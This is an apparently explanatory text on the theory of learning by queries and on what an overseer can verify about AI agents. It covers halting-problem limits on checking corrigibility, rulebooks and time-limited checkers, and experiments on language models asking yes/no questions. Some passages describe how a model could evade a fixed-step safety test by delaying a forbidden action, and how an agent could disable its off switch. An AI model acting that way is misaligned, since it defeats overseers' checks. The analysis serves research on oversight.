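The difficulty now lies with the answerer, who must answer questions that no algorithm can answer in general. An AI model is a program, so it could not answer all of them correctly even if it were perfectly honest. The theorem shows what a questioner could learn from an answerer with unlimited knowledge, but an overseer has no such answerer to question.

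The overseer might hope to make up for a weak language with more computing power. Stephan models this with an oracle that supplies facts about computation but nothing about F. He compares it to a Mastermind strategy book printed before the opponent chose the code. The book can help a player choose good questions, but it doesn't contain the code. For the languages with successor, order or plus, he shows that an oracle lets a query machine learn all computable functions only if it would also let a passive learner do so.

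### Exchanging a quantifier block for mind changes

The machine for plus and times can also manage with one block if it may revise its guess. Kinber and Zeugmann proved that this exchange works in general, and Gasarch and colleagues give a shorter version of the proof. For every d and every language considered here,

Q_{d+1}EX₀ ⊆ Q_dEX.

If one machine can learn a set of functions using questions with d + 1 quantifier blocks and a single guess, another can learn the same set using questions with d blocks and finitely many mind changes. Gasarch and Smith had already proved the case d = 0, in which the second machine is a passive learner.

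Let M be the first machine and M′ the second. Suppose M asks a question of the form "Is there an x such that for all y …?", with d + 1 blocks. M′ isn't allowed to ask this, but it can substitute a particular number for x to get an instance with only d blocks. If the true answer to M's question is "no", so is the answer to every instance. If the true answer is "yes", the answer to some instance is "yes", and M′ will find that instance by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on.

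M′ therefore simulates M. It passes on any question with at most d blocks unchanged, and deals with a question with d + 1 blocks as follows:

1. It tells M that the answer is "no" and lets M continue.
2. In the meantime it tests instances of every question to which it has given a provisional "no", alternating between them so that every instance gets its turn.
3. If an instance gets a "yes", M′ records "yes" as the permanent answer to the original question and restarts M from the beginning.

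Whenever M makes its guess, M′ outputs it and keeps testing. If M's question starts with several "there is" quantifiers, M′ runs through all combinations of numbers. If it starts with "for all", M′ assumes the answer is "yes" and looks for a counterexample.

M′ eventually settles on a correct program. If M received only true answers, it would ask finitely many questions and then output that program. M′ answers the first of these questions correctly, either immediately or after finitely many tests, and never changes that answer again. M then asks the same second question as it would with only true answers, and M′ also answers this one correctly after finitely many tests. The same holds for each later question until M outputs its program. Any answers that are still provisional are then true, so no test can overturn them, and M′ never restarts M again.

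If M never asks more than k questions before guessing, M′ makes at most 2^k guesses. The answers can be written as a string of digits, with 0 for each provisional answer and 1 for each corrected one. A restart changes a 0 to a 1 and keeps the earlier digits, so the string only moves up in dictionary order. Questions with at most d blocks have fixed answers and can only reduce the number of possible strings. In general, though, the number of questions M asks depends on the unknown function, and no limit holds for all functions in the set.

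The train with two steps shows the exchange for d = 0. The machine with one quantifier asked whether each delay would last forever and guessed once. The passive learner assumes that each delay will last forever. It first guesses that the train is always on time, revises this on day 10, and reaches the right program when it revises again on day 50. Every later day agrees with this program, but the learner can't be sure it is right, because every day from 10 to 49 also agreed with the previous guess.

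When the language has plus and times, the exchange replaces the question "Does program e compute F?" with the existential question "Does program e halt on x with output F(x)?" for each x. M′ starts with the first program and moves to the next whenever the answer is "no". After finitely many moves, it reaches a program that never gets a "no".

The drawback of the exchange is that the questioner never knows that she has finished. M waits until it has the answers it needs and then outputs one final guess, whereas M′ outputs a guess that may still change, and nothing marks the last change. If a recognisable sign always marked it, M′ could wait for the sign and guess only once, but no passive learner can do that for step functions. An overseer in this position would have a description of the model that had passed every test so far, and she could be certain that her descriptions would become correct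 at some point, but she would never know when she could start relying on them.

The proof requires M to guess only once. If M may change its mind, it can keep asking questions after its first guess, and each new question can force M′ to restart M. Kinber and Zeugmann suspected that the exchange fails in this case, but they proved a version of it that uses a team of machines. Gasarch and colleagues confirmed the suspicion for plus and order. They gave a set that a machine can learn with two blocks and one mind change, but not with existential questions and any number of mind changes. Their example relies on repairing a program with a single error.

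The exchange does not work in reverse for plus and order either. For every n, there is a collection of sets that a passive learner can learn with n + 1 mind changes but no query machine can learn with n, however many blocks its questions have. In Gasarch and Hird's argument, the collection consists of a very sparse set W and all the sets that differ from it in at most n + 1 places. A passive learner first guesses W and revises its guess whenever it sees a difference, so it needs at most n + 1 mind changes. An adversary answers a query machine's questions as if the set were W until the machine guesses W. Some set that differs from W in one place fits all the answers so far, so the adversary switches to that set and continues, then to one that differs in two places, and so on. After n mind changes the machine cannot revise its guess again, but the adversary can switch once more. W must be so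 sparse that finitely many questions with plus and order never rule out one further difference. Gasarch and Hird prove similar results for languages that have successor, order and a test for factorials or for perfect squares.

More computing power can't fully make up for one fewer mind change either. Gasarch and Pleszkoch (1989), in *Learning via Queries to an Oracle*, found that this holds for passive learners given access to any oracle, however powerful.

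## A single error that existential questions cannot repair

The set that separates two quantifier blocks from one consists of functions that describe themselves with at most one error. F(0) is the number of a program that computes F correctly on every input except perhaps one. An overseer would be in a similar position if a model gave her a description of its own behaviour that was correct on every prompt except perhaps one.

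Kinber and Zeugmann announced in 1989 that existential questions with plus and order can't always correct even one error. They left open whether more quantifier blocks would help. Theorem 4 of *Learning via Queries with Teams and Anomalies*, by Gasarch and colleagues, shows that one more block is enough to repair the error in their example.

### The functions

Say that a value recurs if F takes it on infinitely many inputs. Every function in the class fits one of two descriptions:

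- The named program is sound. It computes F on every input, and no value of F recurs.
- The named program is faulty. It gives a wrong value or runs forever on exactly one input. Exactly one value r recurs, and the faulty input comes no later than the first r.

Here is one function of each sort, with made-up program numbers:

| Input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
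| Function g | 8 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
| Program 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
| Function h | 7 | 10 | 11 | 5 | 12 | 5 | 13 | 5 | 14 |
| Program 7 | 7 | 10 | 11 | runs forever | 12 | 5 | 13 | 5 | 14 |

The values of g rise by one at each step from input 1 onwards, so none of them repeats. In h, the value 5 appears on every odd input from 3 onwards.

A passive learner that tolerates one anomaly only has to read F(0), output that number and never revise it. The result is perfect for g and has one anomaly for h, at input 3.

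A questioner with two blocks and the order symbol can remove the anomaly. She also starts by guessing program F(0). Then she asks, for r = 0, 1, 2 and so on, "Does every x have a later y with F(y) = r?" For g the answer is always "no", so she keeps her first guess, which is correct. For h she gets a "yes" at r = 5. She finds the first 5 at input 3 and asks for the values up to that point. She then changes her guess once, to a correct program that looks up inputs 0 to 3 in a list and runs program 7 on all others.

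A questioner limited to existential questions can ask whether 5 appears anywhere beyond input 1,000, or beyond 1,000,000. For h the answer is always "yes". But the class also contains functions in which 5 appears a billion times and then never again, and whose named program is sound. She can't tell from any number of these answers which sort of function she has. By the theorem, cleverer existential questions don't solve the problem either, even if she may use plus and order and change her mind any finite number of times.

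### The adversary's construction

Let M be any machine that asks existential questions with plus and order. An adversary simulates M, answers its questions and builds a function that belongs to the class and on which M fails. The argument below follows Gasarch and colleagues' proof, but takes some bookkeeping from a later proof in the same paper.

The adversary follows an algorithm, so a program can carry out the construction of F. Given an input, the program runs the construction until the adversary fixes F's value there, then outputs that value. If the adversary never fixes one, the program runs forever. By the recursion theorem, a standard result, the program can use its own number, e, so the adversary can begin by setting F(0) = e. F(0) is then the number of a program that computes F.

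He works in stages. At the start of a stage, he has fixed the values of F from 0 up to some point, and M's current guess is program j. (If M has made no guess yet, j can be any program that never halts.)

1. He leaves the next input, p, open. He also picks a number r that is larger than every value used so far. For now he answers M's questions as if F(p) = r.
2. He takes M's next question and checks whether some finite run of further values would make the answer "yes". Each new value must be either r or larger than every value used so far. If there is such a run, he adopts it and answers "yes". Otherwise he answers "no".
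3. He gives the next input the value r, runs program j on input p for a few more steps, and goes back to step 2.

The stage ends as soon as one of two things happens:

- M replaces its guess. The adversary then fixes F(p) = r and keeps all his answers.
- Program j halts on p. The adversary then gives p a new, larger value that differs from j's output, so j is wrong at p. His answers during this stage assumed that F(p) = r, so he withdraws them and takes the simulated M back to the start of the stage. He then answers the first question of the stage again, this time for good, by the same rule but without r.

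Either way, he never uses r again, and the next stage begins with a new open point and a new r.

Step 2 works because nothing the adversary does later can make his answers to existential questions false. A "yes" depends on finitely many numbers and finitely many values of F, so it stays true once he has fixed those values. He answers "no" only if no permitted continuation would make the answer "yes", and everything he does afterwards is a permitted continuation.

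He also needs an algorithm for the check in step 2. The question depends on F at only finitely many places, so he is checking whether some places and values satisfy certain conditions. Since the language has only plus and order, these conditions belong to Presburger arithmetic, and an algorithm can decide whether they have a solution. If the language also had multiplication, no algorithm could do this in general.

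Suppose every stage ends. Then the adversary eventually fixes every value, and program e computes the resulting function F. No value recurs, because he abandons each r and all other new values keep getting larger. So F belongs to the class and its named program is sound. Every answer he kept is true of F, and he permanently settles at least one question in every stage. If M settles on some program j, then every later stage ends because j halts with the wrong output on the open point, so j is wrong on infinitely many inputs.

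Now suppose some stage never ends. Program e then gives a value on every input except p, where it runs forever. Let F be the function that agrees with e everywhere else and has F(p) = r. The value r recurs, no other value does, and r first appears at p, so F belongs to the class and its named program is faulty. All of M's answers are true of F. The stage would have ended if M had dropped its guess j or if j had halted on p, so M settles on j, which fails at p.

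One sensible-looking M first guesses program e and adds a correction once some value has appeared a thousand times. In the first stage, the open point is input 1. After r has appeared a thousand times, M switches to a program that outputs r on input 1 and otherwise runs e. The adversary then fixes F(1) = r, so e now also outputs r on input 1 and the correction was unnecessary. He opens a new point with a new recurring value, and M's corrected program runs e there and gets no output. The same thing happens after each further correction, and if M ever stops adding them, its final program fails at the current open point.

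M can ask for the value at the open point at any time, and in the endless stage it gets the true answer, but it can't find out whether program e will ever produce that value by itself. M could learn this by asking the question with two blocks, "Does r recur forever?" The true answer is "yes" if the stage never ends and "no" if it does. The adversary can't compute which will happen, and no finite run of values would make either answer safe.

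(As printed, the definition of the class has a further clause. If the named program is faulty, no value other than r may repeat after the first r. Existential questions would then be enough, because the questioner could ask whether two different values each repeat beyond a given point. For late enough points, the answer is always "no" if the program is faulty. If it is sound, either the answer is always "yes" or all repetition eventually stops, which another existential question reveals. The theorem holds for the class without this clause.)

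### What a second block adds

Every set that is learnable with existential questions is also learnable with questions of up to two blocks, so the theorem gives a strict gain:

Q₁EX[+, <] ⊂ Q₂EX[+, <].

The extra power comes from the second block, not the order symbol. Theorem 5 of the same paper gives a set that a machine can learn using questions with two blocks and no extra symbols, but cannot learn using existential questions with plus and order. Gasarch and colleagues describe the gain as another level in a suspected infinite hierarchy, in which each further block would allow a machine to learn more.

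### Two questioners in place of one

Two existential questioners can cover the class together. One always guesses program F(0). The other assumes that this program is faulty and searches for the recurring value. It starts with 0, asking whether 0 appears beyond input 0, beyond input 1, and so on. Each time the answer is "no", it moves to the next value. While testing a value, it guesses the named program corrected with a list of the true values up to that value's first appearance. If the named program is faulty, the search settles on r and the guess is correct. If the program is sound, the search never settles, but the first questioner is correct.

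Nobody tells the overseer which of the two to believe. If existential questions let her eventually settle on the right one, she could combine that method with the two questioners to make a single machine that learned the class. Theorem 4 rules out such a machine.

The same approach works in general. Write [1, n] for a team of n learners of which at least one must succeed. Then, for every language considered here,

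Q_{d+1}EX_c ⊆ [1, c+1] Q_dEX.

If a machine M changes its mind at most c times, it makes at most c + 1 guesses, and the last one is correct. Each team member simulates M and outputs only one of these guesses, with the first member taking the first guess, the second member the second, and so on. Each member would then make only a single guess, so by the exchange theorem it could use one fewer quantifier block if it were allowed to change its mind.

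When the team members are passive learners, c + 1 is the smallest number that always suffices. Gasarch and colleagues show this with functions whose inputs are split into c + 1 interleaved tracks. For c = 2, the first track is the inputs 0, 3, 6, …, the second is 1, 4, 7, … and the third is 2, 5, 8, …. The first track repeats the number of a program. If the second eventually repeats a single number forever, that number names the correct program instead. If the third also ends up repeating this number, every track is constant from some point on, and the questioner can write the program herself. She detects these patterns by asking, for example, "Does this track have the value 40 from input 100 on?", and she changes her mind at most twice. No two passive learners can cover all these functions, even if they may keep changing their guesses as long as all but finitely many guesses are correct.

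If a questioner may use two blocks, successor and order, she can learn the union of these sets for all c with a single guess. No finite team of passive learners can learn this union. Gasarch and Hird also show that no finite team of questioners using plus and order can learn all computable sets, even if each final program may have some fixed number of anomalies.

### Exchanging errors for team members

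Theorem 4 uses a single error, but the argument extends to any number. Theorem 15 of the same paper changes the class so that a faulty program may fail on up to a + 1 inputs, none later than the first r. A passive learner that tolerates a + 1 anomalies can still output F(0), and a questioner with two blocks can repair everything with one mind change. Existential questions with plus and order fail even if the final program is allowed a anomalies.

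The adversary only has to leave a + 1 neighbouring inputs open. He assigns r provisionally to the last of them and other new values to the rest, and he ends the stage if the current guess halts on any of them. If the stage never ends, the guess fails on all a + 1. So each additional permitted error makes more sets learnable:

Q₁EX[+, <] ⊂ Q₁EX¹[+, <] ⊂ Q₁EX²[+, <] ⊂ …

Existential questions therefore can't fully make up for one fewer permitted error, nor can permitted errors replace the questions. The set described earlier combines functions that name their own program with functions that are 0 from some point on. A learner that asks existential questions can learn this set with no errors, but a passive learner can't learn it however many errors are allowed.

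However, Gasarch and Hird state that a team of *d*(*a* + 1) questioners whose final programs must be perfect can replace a team of *d* questioners whose final programs may have up to *a* errors. A team of two can therefore replace one questioner who is allowed one error. Suppose the original questioner has settled on a program with at most one error. One team member keeps this program. The other runs it on all inputs in parallel, finds the smallest input on which it hasn't yet produced the right value, and writes the right value into the program for that input. If there is exactly one error, the program eventually produces the right value on every smaller input, so this member ends up correcting only the error.

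Even two passive learners can do this for the class in Theorem 4. Gasarch and colleagues mention Pitt's result that a team of n passive learners can learn exactly the sets that one passive learner can learn with probability 1/n. Here the single learner could toss a coin at the start to decide whether to trust the named program or keep correcting it.

The member that keeps correcting the program also shows that the failure in Theorem 4 is a failure to settle on a final program. If the named program is sound, this member moves its correction from one input to the next forever, but it always writes in a true value, so every guess computes F. If the named program is faulty, the member's guesses are correct from some point on. One passive learner can therefore produce only correct programs after finitely many mistakes, although it may never stop replacing them. An existential questioner could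 do the same, but she couldn't make one of these programs her final answer in every case. Kinber and Zeugmann report a set for which the gap is wider. A passive learner can learn it in this looser sense, but existential questions with plus and order can't lead to a final program for it, even one that may have any finite number of anomalies.

### What carries over to an overseer

The proof depends on programs that may run forever. If the named program halts on every input, even a passive learner can repair it. The learner runs the program on 0, 1, 2 and so on, compares each output with the true value, and corrects the one that differs. This takes one mind change and no quantifiers. An overseer can create the same conditions by requiring a description that gives a prediction for every prompt within a fixed time. She would then eventually find a single error, but she couldn't know in advance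 how long that would take.

*Asking questions versus verifiability* (Gasarch and Velauthapillai, 1992) studies learners whose guesses must all be programs that halt on every input. Asking questions increases what such a learner can learn if the number of times it may change its mind has a fixed limit, but not if it may change its mind any finite number of times.

The theorem also applies only when there are infinitely many inputs. If a model accepts only binary prompts of up to 100 digits, Theorem 4 doesn't rule out success, because the overseer could in principle ask about each prompt and write down a complete table. The table would have about 2.5 × 10^30 entries, so in practice she would have to rely on some other argument.

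The theorem is also a worst-case result. The adversary designs a function to defeat one particular machine, and another machine may learn that function easily. The theorem doesn't establish how often a questioner would meet such a function if no adversary had constructed it.

The theorem assumes that every answer is true. The negative result therefore also holds for an answerer that might lie, as with the trigger search, but the positive results about two blocks and about teams of questioners do not.

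The result applies to questions with plus and order. With plus and times, the questioner can use existential questions to ask about halting, as described earlier. In the example, she asks whether program 7 halts with the right output on 0, 1, 2 and so on, gets a "no" at input 3, writes in the value 5, and has the correct program after one mind change. But she again needs an answerer who knows more than any algorithm could supply.

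## Asking whether a model will ever break a rule

An overseer who has all the code can also face questions that no algorithm can answer. Suppose she wants to know whether an AI agent will ever disable its off switch. The answer is one bit, and the question has a single quantifier block ("is there a step at which the agent disables the switch?"). Yet no algorithm can answer it correctly for every agent, even with unlimited time to study the code.

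### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program ever halts on a given input. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm solves it. Suppose an algorithm D always gave the right answer. With every program assigned a number, someone could write a program G that takes a number n and uses D to check whether program n halts on input n. If D's answer is "halts", G runs forever; otherwise G halts. Given its own number as input, G halts exactly when D's answer is that it doesn't, so D is wrong about G.

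Anyone can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does. But no procedure can confirm every case of a program that never halts, because running that procedure alongside the program would solve the halting problem. (The adversary in the one-error theorem made use of the same gap, since nobody could compute whether a stage would end.)

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) applies this to corrigibility, an agent's openness to correction and shutdown. A corrigible agent shuts down when asked, doesn't interfere with its off switch, creates only sub-agents that obey the same rules, and otherwise pursues its task. Nayebi proposes building such agents from five separate goals in strict order of priority, with deference to the human first and the task last. But an attacker might overwrite these goals, and the overseer would then have to examine the agent without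 being able to assume anything about it.

No algorithm can tell, for every agent, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. For any program P, we can build an agent that idles while it simulates P and takes one forbidden action if the simulation halts. This agent eventually violates corrigibility if and only if P halts, so such an algorithm would solve the halting problem.

Almost any other rule about behaviour leads to the same result. No algorithm can decide whether a program's input-output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do (Rice's theorem, 1953). The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's description, such as having at most 100 states (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*). So the overseer can always check whether the code contains a forbidden instruction,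 but can't always tell whether the program will ever carry it out.

### Confirming violations and confirming safety

The arithmetical hierarchy ranks such questions by their quantifier blocks. Each question consists of a check that an algorithm can always complete, such as "Has the program broken the rule by step t?", with quantifiers over the natural numbers in front. A question is at level Σₙ if it has n alternating blocks and the first is "there is", and at level Πₙ if the first is "for all". A question is in Σ₁ exactly when a search can confirm every true "yes". If a question is in both Σ₁ and Π₁, an algorithm can decide it by searching for a "yes" and a "no" at the same time.

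Here the blocks measure how hard a question is to answer for someone who already has the program, whereas in query inference they measured what a questioner could ask about an unknown function.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper who must decide from the code whether each one may run. The gatekeeper applies one of three rules:

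| Rule | Compliance, in quantifiers | Level | Can a search confirm every violation? | Can a search confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never take the forbidden action | For every t, the program has not taken it by step t | Π₁ | Yes | No |
| Publish the same sequence whether a secret bit is 0 or 1 | For every value published in one run, there is a time by which the other run has published it at the same position | Π₂ | No | No |
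| Eventually answer every request | For every request, there is a time by which the program has answered it | Π₂ | No | No |

The second rule is harder to check than the first because a run that hasn't published a value may still do so. If only one of the two runs has published a value, the program may be leaking the secret, or the other run may just be slower. The third rule requires that every request eventually get an answer. Past answers don't show that the next request will get one, and a request that has waited a long time may still be answered.

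Pérez-Acle then asks what a written rulebook could achieve. The rulebook must be finite, and it can approve a program only based on a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that an algorithm can check. The search for a certificate may take any amount of time. Such rulebooks cover exactly the sets whose members a search can confirm, so any rulebook that approves every program that obeys the first rule also approves at least one that breaks it. A rulebook that prohibits programs instead of approving them can be complete for this rule, because the number of the step at which a program takes the forbidden action is a certificate that the program breaks the rule. For the other two rules, neither kind of rulebook can be complete.

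Even when a program is short, we may not know whether it will ever break a rule. One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and takes the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10^18, but they have no proof.

If a rulebook never approves an unsafe program, we can also construct a safe program that it omits. Let q be a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and takes the forbidden action if it finds one. If the rulebook approved q, q would find the certificate and take the forbidden action, so no certificate exists. The search therefore never ends, and q is safe but unapproved. Its code is only a constant amount longer than that of the certificate checker. An overseer who knows that her rulebook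 is sound can use this argument to add q as a special case, but the extended rulebook omits another program for the same reason.

### Giving the overseer an oracle

Nayebi's Corollary 1 is meant to rule out getting around the problem with debate or similar protocols, which might seem to give the overseer powers that a plain algorithm lacks. It represents each protocol by the set of its valid transcripts and gives the overseer an oracle for checking whether a given transcript is in that set.

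Nayebi places amplification at the decidable level because it breaks a question into a finite tree of sub-questions, which an algorithm can replay in full. Debate is at the same level because its transcripts have bounded length. Nayebi places prover-estimator debate, a variant for debaters with limited computing power, in Σ₁, along with one version of Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a cautious "scientist" AI.

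The corollary extends the halting argument to machines with an oracle, which cannot solve the halting problem for machines that have the same oracle. So if the agents can also consult the oracle, the overseer still can't decide which of them will ever commit a violation. A stronger oracle can settle this question, but the same question about agents that use the stronger oracle is harder.

This argument is sound, but it is less relevant to existing protocols than the corollary suggests. Prover-estimator debate reaches Σ₁ only because Nayebi's proof allows one extra query during the replay, about whether some program halts. Bengio's proposal also needs added queries about halting to reach Σ₁. Without these additions, all the protocols are at the decidable level. The overseer could compute a decidable oracle's answers herself, so for these protocols the corollary only restates the original halting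 result. Even a judge who could decide every problem in PSPACE would be at this level, because all those problems are decidable.

The argument also depends on giving the agents the same oracle as the overseer. If only the overseer had an oracle for the halting problem, she could decide whether any ordinary program ever takes a forbidden action by asking whether a second program, which runs the first and stops at the first violation, ever halts. Pérez-Acle proves this, and also that the halting oracle would not be enough for the secrecy and response rules. Neither real overseers nor the agents they examine have a halting oracle.

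The corollary also has a slip: it places the set of agents that commit violations at level Πₖ₊₁ when the oracle is at level Σₖ, but the proof establishes this level for the agents that never commit one. Without an oracle, the violating agents form a Σ₁ set. If that set were also in Π₁, an algorithm could decide it, which would contradict Nayebi's halting result. The slip doesn't affect the undecidability result.

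### Setting a time limit

The overseer can avoid undecidability by asking only whether the agent breaks a rule in its first H steps. If the agent is deterministic and its environment is fixed, she can find out by running it for H steps.

Nayebi claims that, for agents that make random choices, an efficient randomised algorithm can decide whether the probability of a violation within H steps is exactly zero, even when the audit adds random noise to each result to protect private data. The proposed test scores each run 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and declares the agent safe if the average over many runs is below 1/4. But an agent that commits a violation in 10% of its runs averages about 0.1, so it will usually pass.

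A cleverer test is unlikely to achieve what Nayebi claims. An agent could guess a solution to a puzzle at random and break the rule only if the guess is correct. The probability of a violation is then zero exactly when the puzzle has no solution. An efficient test for zero probability would therefore give an efficient randomised algorithm for every problem in NP, and few complexity theorists believe such algorithms exist.

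As with the random samples that replaced equivalence queries, enough runs without a violation are good evidence for the weaker conclusion that violations within H steps are rare. But they reveal little about a violation that needs a rare trigger. Nayebi suggests horizons of thousands of tokens, the length that current red-team tests use.

Pérez-Acle shows that an overseer can't always save time by reading a program's code instead of running it. For any checker and any time limit T, there is a short program that runs the checker on its own code. The program takes the forbidden action if the verdict is "safe" and does nothing if it is "unsafe". Any verdict that arrives early enough for the program to act within T steps is wrong. A checker that is right about every program must therefore sometimes spend T steps, up to a constant factor, which is as long as running the program would take.

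Pérez-Acle tried this on eight checkers with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the program for the full time was right about the program written against it at every limit. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that simulated half the steps and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction.

Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a finite number of steps is enough to determine whether a program will ever break a rule. A program that uses m bits of memory has at most 2^m possible states. If it hasn't broken the rule after 2^m steps, it has returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. For 100 bits, that is about 10^30 steps.

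Pérez-Acle concludes that an always-correct checker needs on the order of 2^m steps in the worst case. This holds if the checker must judge what arbitrary programs do in 2^m steps, but not necessarily if it only has to judge programs with m bits of memory. The hard program has to run the checker, and if it could do so in m bits, the checker would be wrong about it, so the hard program for an always-correct checker needs more than m bits. Judging only m-bit programs is a problem in PSPACE, and nobody has proved that PSPACE problems require more than polynomial time. The same argument does show that a checker that is right about every m-bit program must itself use about m bits of memory or more.

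### Choosing which programs to admit

These limits apply only to checkers that must give a correct verdict on every program. If a checker may answer "don't know" instead, an overseer can refuse any program that gets this answer. She then rejects some safe programs but never admits an unsafe one.

Pérez-Acle describes her task as finding a checkable set that contains every program she must admit and no program that breaks the rule. The set may leave out other safe programs. For example, if the only programs she must admit are those that load a number and return it, she can recognise them by their form and refuse everything else.

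Some existing systems work this way. eBPF runs small extension programs inside an operating system's kernel, and its verifier admits only programs it can prove safe. Ethereum limits the computation in each transaction. Other systems use a monitor that intercepts a forbidden operation when a program attempts it, so nobody has to predict whether the program will.

Some checks refuse more safe programs than others. Pérez-Acle examined every possible machine with three to five states and admitted only those with no forbidden action anywhere in their description. This check admitted 71.9% of the safe three-state machines but only 47.3% of the safe five-state ones. More careful methods did better on short programs. They were applied to all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in a simple language, and they correctly classified 98.2% as safe or unsafe and left the rest undecided.

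Hard cases were also rare among 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% of the programs broke the rule. An 8-step test missed 30.2% of the violators among the longest programs, while a 128-step test missed none among programs of any length. An overseer can't rely on these figures if a model designs a harmful program to pass the test. The program could count to a large number before taking the forbidden action, and any test with a fixed number of steps would miss the violation if the count were long enough.

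The overseer can instead require the model to supply a proof of safety with each program, an approach known as proof-carrying code. The model has to search for the proof, and she only has to check it. A valid proof doesn't depend on the model's honesty, unlike a "yes" to "Is this program safe?" If the model can't find a proof, she rejects the program, even though it may be safe.

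## Yes/no questions put to language models

Few language models have been proven safe, so an overseer who wants to know something about one usually has to ask it questions. Most experiments on this kind of questioning start with an easier case, in which the answerer tries to tell the truth and the hard part is choosing good questions.

### The information in a question

In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) had people and language models play a cooperative version of the board game Battleship. One player, the Captain, has to sink ships on an 8-by-8 board that is mostly hidden from her at first. The other, the Spotter, sees the whole board but may only answer yes or no. On each turn the Captain either asks a question or takes a shot, with a limit of 15 questions and 40 shots per game.

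Grand and colleagues rate each question by its expected information gain, the number of bits by which the answer should reduce the Captain's uncertainty about the board. Let p be the probability that the true answer is "yes", given everything she knows, and let ε be the probability that the Spotter gets the answer wrong. The gain is

H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε),

where H(x) is the entropy of a yes/no answer that has probability x of being "yes". The first term is her uncertainty about the answer she will hear. The second is the part of that uncertainty that comes from the Spotter's mistakes and has nothing to do with the board.

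If the Spotter makes no mistakes, the answer to a question with an even chance of a "yes" provides one bit of information. At the 10% error rate that Grand and colleagues assumed for the Captain's calculations, it provides 0.531 bits, and the answer to a question with a one-in-eight chance of a "yes" provides 0.253. At 0.531 bits per answer, the overseer with a million phrases would need at least 38 questions to gain the 20 bits needed to identify the trigger.

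To estimate p, a computer samples many boards that fit what the Captain has seen. A language model translates her question into a short program, which the computer runs on every sampled board. After she gets an answer, the computer multiplies the weights of the boards that agree with it by 0.9 and the weights of the others by 0.1, so one wrong answer can't eliminate the true board.

Forty-two people played 126 games, and as Spotters they answered 92.5% of the questions correctly. Grand and colleagues put the same 931 questions to 15 language models. GPT-4o-mini got 52.5% right, close to guessing, while the best models matched the people. Many models did much better when they wrote a program to work out the answer. GPT-4.1, for example, rose from 75.2% to 90.9%. Models had the most trouble with questions that depended on the earlier conversation, such as "Is it longer than 3 tiles?" GPT-4o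 answered 60.4% of these questions correctly and 72.8% of the others, whereas people did about equally well on both.

The weaker models wasted questions as Captains. Of the questions Llama-4-Scout asked, 18.5% had an expected gain of zero because the answer already followed from what the model had seen. Grand and colleagues then had each model propose up to ten questions and used the formula to pick the best one. The share of useless questions fell to 0.2%, and the best average gain reached 94.2% of the 0.531-bit ceiling.

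Better questions alone hardly improved play. The targeting score, which is 1 for a player who hits every ship square and nothing else, rose by less than 0.03 for Llama-4-Scout and GPT-4o. Both models improved much more once the sampled boards also determined where to shoot and when to stop asking. Llama-4-Scout had been receiving useful answers but failing to work out what they implied. With the change, its score rose from 0.367 to 0.764, above GPT-5's 0.716, at about 1% of GPT-5's cost. Its win rate against the human players rose from 8% to 82%.

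### Questions for the worst case

Expected information gain depends on how likely the questioner thinks each possibility is. Those probabilities may be misleading if an opponent chooses the hidden item. *Game of Thought* treats choosing questions as a zero-sum game between the questioner and an opponent who wants the search to take as long as possible.

Suppose there are three items and three available questions, each of which separates a different item from the other two. If the questioner always starts with the same question, the opponent picks an item that it doesn't isolate, and the questioner needs two questions. If she picks her first question at random, she has a one-in-three chance of isolating the item at once, whichever it is, so the expected number of questions falls to 5/3. Natural questions rarely split the candidates evenly, so choosing among them at random can reduce the expected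 number needed against such an opponent.

For larger games, a language model proposes three questions, works out which items each would leave, and does the same for two further rounds. A standard game-solving algorithm then computes how often to choose each of the three. With GPT-4.1 and a list of 100 diseases, the hardest disease took 12.2 questions on average. An earlier method that maximises expected information gain took 13, and GPT-4.1 without any planning took 16.8. The theoretical minimum, if any question is allowed, is about 6.6. The models could split the list more evenly with questions such as whether a name begins with a letter from A to M, but such questions were excluded because a person might find them hard to answer.

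The method can only choose among the questions the model proposes. In one test with 25 dog and cat breeds, every question counted 100 times as much if one particular breed was the hidden item, so the best first question was whether the hidden item was that breed. The method asked this question first when the experimenters added it to the list of proposals, and did much worse when they didn't. The method also assumes that every answer is true.

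Planning helps most with models that ask poor questions unaided. In *CA-BED* (2026), GPT-5.4-nano identified the item in 28.8% of Twenty Questions games when it made up its own questions and in 82.0% with planning based on expected information. Gemini-3.1-flash-lite rose from 61.3% to 82.9%.

Some models also ask too few questions. *InteractComp* (2025) gave search agents ambiguous requests and let them ask clarifying questions, which were answered only with "yes", "no" or "I don't know". When GPT-5 had to ask at least eight questions before answering, its accuracy doubled from 20% to 40%. Allowing full-sentence answers helped less, with GPT-5 reaching 25.71%, compared with 67.88% when it received the missing context at the start. The restriction on answers was therefore not the main obstacle.

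### Searching for an idea

In the game by Gao and colleagues, a model asks yes/no questions to try to rediscover the idea of a published paper. It has to think of the possible ideas itself, whereas Battleship and Twenty Questions come with a known set of possibilities. The papers were 200 from a 2026 machine-learning conference. After every ten questions, the model wrote down its best guess, and three other models rated from 1 to 10 how much of the paper's idea the guess contained.

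The first ten questions raised the score by 1.3 to 3.2 points, depending on the model, and the next twenty raised it by only 0.2 to 0.8. Over the last seventy, three of the six models gained almost nothing, two improved slowly, and only GPT-5.4 kept improving steadily. A hundred answers could in theory carry 158 bits, but most of the models made little use of the answers after the thirtieth.

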